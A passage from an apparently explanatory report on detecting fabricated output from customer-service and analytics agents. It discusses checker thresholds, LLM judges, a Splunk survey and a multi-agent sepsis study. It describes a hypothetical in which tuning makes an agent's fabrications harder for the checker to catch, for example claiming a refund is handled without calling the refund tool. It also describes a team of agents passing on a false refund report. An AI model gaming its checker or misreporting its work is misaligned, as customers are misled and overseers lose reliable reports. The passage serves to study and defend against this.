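A new checker also needs a new threshold, since a score of 80 from one model may not mean the same as 80 from another. Fiedler notes that existing guidance recommends rerunning the evaluation on the same human-labelled examples when the checker changes. If the agent changes, the company needs labels for the new agent's work, because the existing examples contain the old agent's mistakes.

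### Tuning the agent to raise its score

A company might also rewrite its agent's instructions, or train the agent, to get better scores from the checker. The scores may then rise because the agent fabricates less or because its fabrications have become harder to detect. Suppose the number of flags falls from 135 to 107 after tuning. These two outcomes would look the same:

| | The agent fabricates less | The fabrications are harder to detect |
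|---|---|---|
| Fabricated messages | 10 | 50 |
| Caught | 8 | 12 |
| Missed | 2 | 38 |
| False alarms | 99 | 95 |
| Total flags | 107 | 107 |

The correction formula can't distinguish them either, because with the old values of *c* and *a* it estimates a failure rate of 1% in both cases. The second outcome could arise if the check looks for amounts that the tool results don't support. The agent might stop writing "$54.04 is on its way" and instead write "your refund is being taken care of" without calling the refund tool.

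Cleanlab's regeneration method applies a mild form of the same pressure, because it always keeps the version with the higher score. If the scorer consistently overlooks some kind of error, the method will tend to favour versions that contain it. Huang and Mueller rightly measured the results with the benchmark's own grading rather than the scores, but they did not test an agent tuned repeatedly against the scorer.

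To tell the two outcomes apart, the company needs human labels on new messages or a check that wasn't used in the tuning. Searching the log for a successful refund call is a good choice, because the agent can't change the result by rewording its message. The company should also track how many tasks the agent completes, since tuning for a single score can lower that number, as it did for Chen and colleagues' shop agent.

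### An analytics platform and an industry survey

Manoj and colleagues at Rakuten India, part of an online shopping group, evaluated a platform that answers employees' questions about business data. Five agents work in a fixed order, including separate agents to retrieve the data, analyse it and write the report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers by comparing their factual claims with the raw query results.

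The judge found no hallucination in 93.0% of answers to the 205 "core" tests and 89.2% of answers to all 260 tests, so the rate for the other 55 was about 75%. The hallucinations were concentrated in tests on a real pricing dataset, particularly those that involved several languages or combined data from two shopping platforms.

Three experts scored 100 of the answers for quality and gave them an average of 4.38 out of 5, compared with the judge's 4.52. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated (0.89). Manoj and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable but slightly generous. However, 4.52 is the judge's average on the core tests only. Its average on all 260 answers was 4.38, the same as the experts'. If the experts' sample came from all 260, the judge could appear generous only because the two averages cover different sets of answers.

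The experts' scores also provide little information about the hallucination rate. The experts scored factual accuracy, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge about whether a particular answer contained a hallucination, so the judge's miss rate is unknown.

Many companies have less evidence than this. In October 2026 Splunk, a monitoring-software company owned by Cisco, published a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 56% of respondents could not measure the quality of their agents' output. While 85% considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% said they could reliably catch it.

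If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents said that they could catch hallucinations but not measure output quality. These respondents may have a tool that flags fabrications but not know how many it misses. The wording of the survey question may also matter. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes the 58% as able to monitor effectively for potential hallucinations, which is a weaker claim than reliably catching them.

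Splunk sells products for this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that companies need them. Gibson (2026), in *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, reports Splunk's conclusion that companies are deploying agents faster than they can monitor them. The survey is better evidence of what staff believe about their checks than of how well the checks work.

The survey also found that 38% of respondents' organisations had no clear owner for AI monitoring. A flag is of little use if the data-science, infrastructure and security teams each expect another team to act on it. Pogorelec calls the time engineers spend double-checking agents' reasoning a "verification tax". In the survey, 14% of respondents said recovery from IT problems had slowed since they started using agents.

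### When no agent checks the whole

Responsibility can also get lost among the agents themselves. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of agents that all used the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but the data made it impossible to meet both.

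The single agent did all the work, while in the team a manager split it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

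Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, so they found fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points on average. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

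Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified these behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although its instructions required it to quote evidence for each one. The explanation held up less well on a second task, a news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having programmers review each other's work, giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably solved the problem, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for its safety, with the authority to change any file.

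Dividing work among agents doesn't always make the results worse. On the Rakuten platform, 93.0% of the five agents' answers to the core tests were free of hallucinations, compared with 72.8% for a single agent with the same model. The Rakuten agents worked in a fixed order, and each received the results of the earlier steps. Unlike the Rakuten tests, the sepsis task measured how agents balanced safety against cost, not whether they fabricated information.

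The same gap in responsibility could still lead to a false report. Suppose one agent looks up order W2890441, a second requests the refund and a third writes to the customer. If the refund fails and the second agent reports only that it requested the refund, the third may write that $54.04 is on its way. To prevent this, the company can make one component responsible for checking the closing message against the log and allow it to hold the message.
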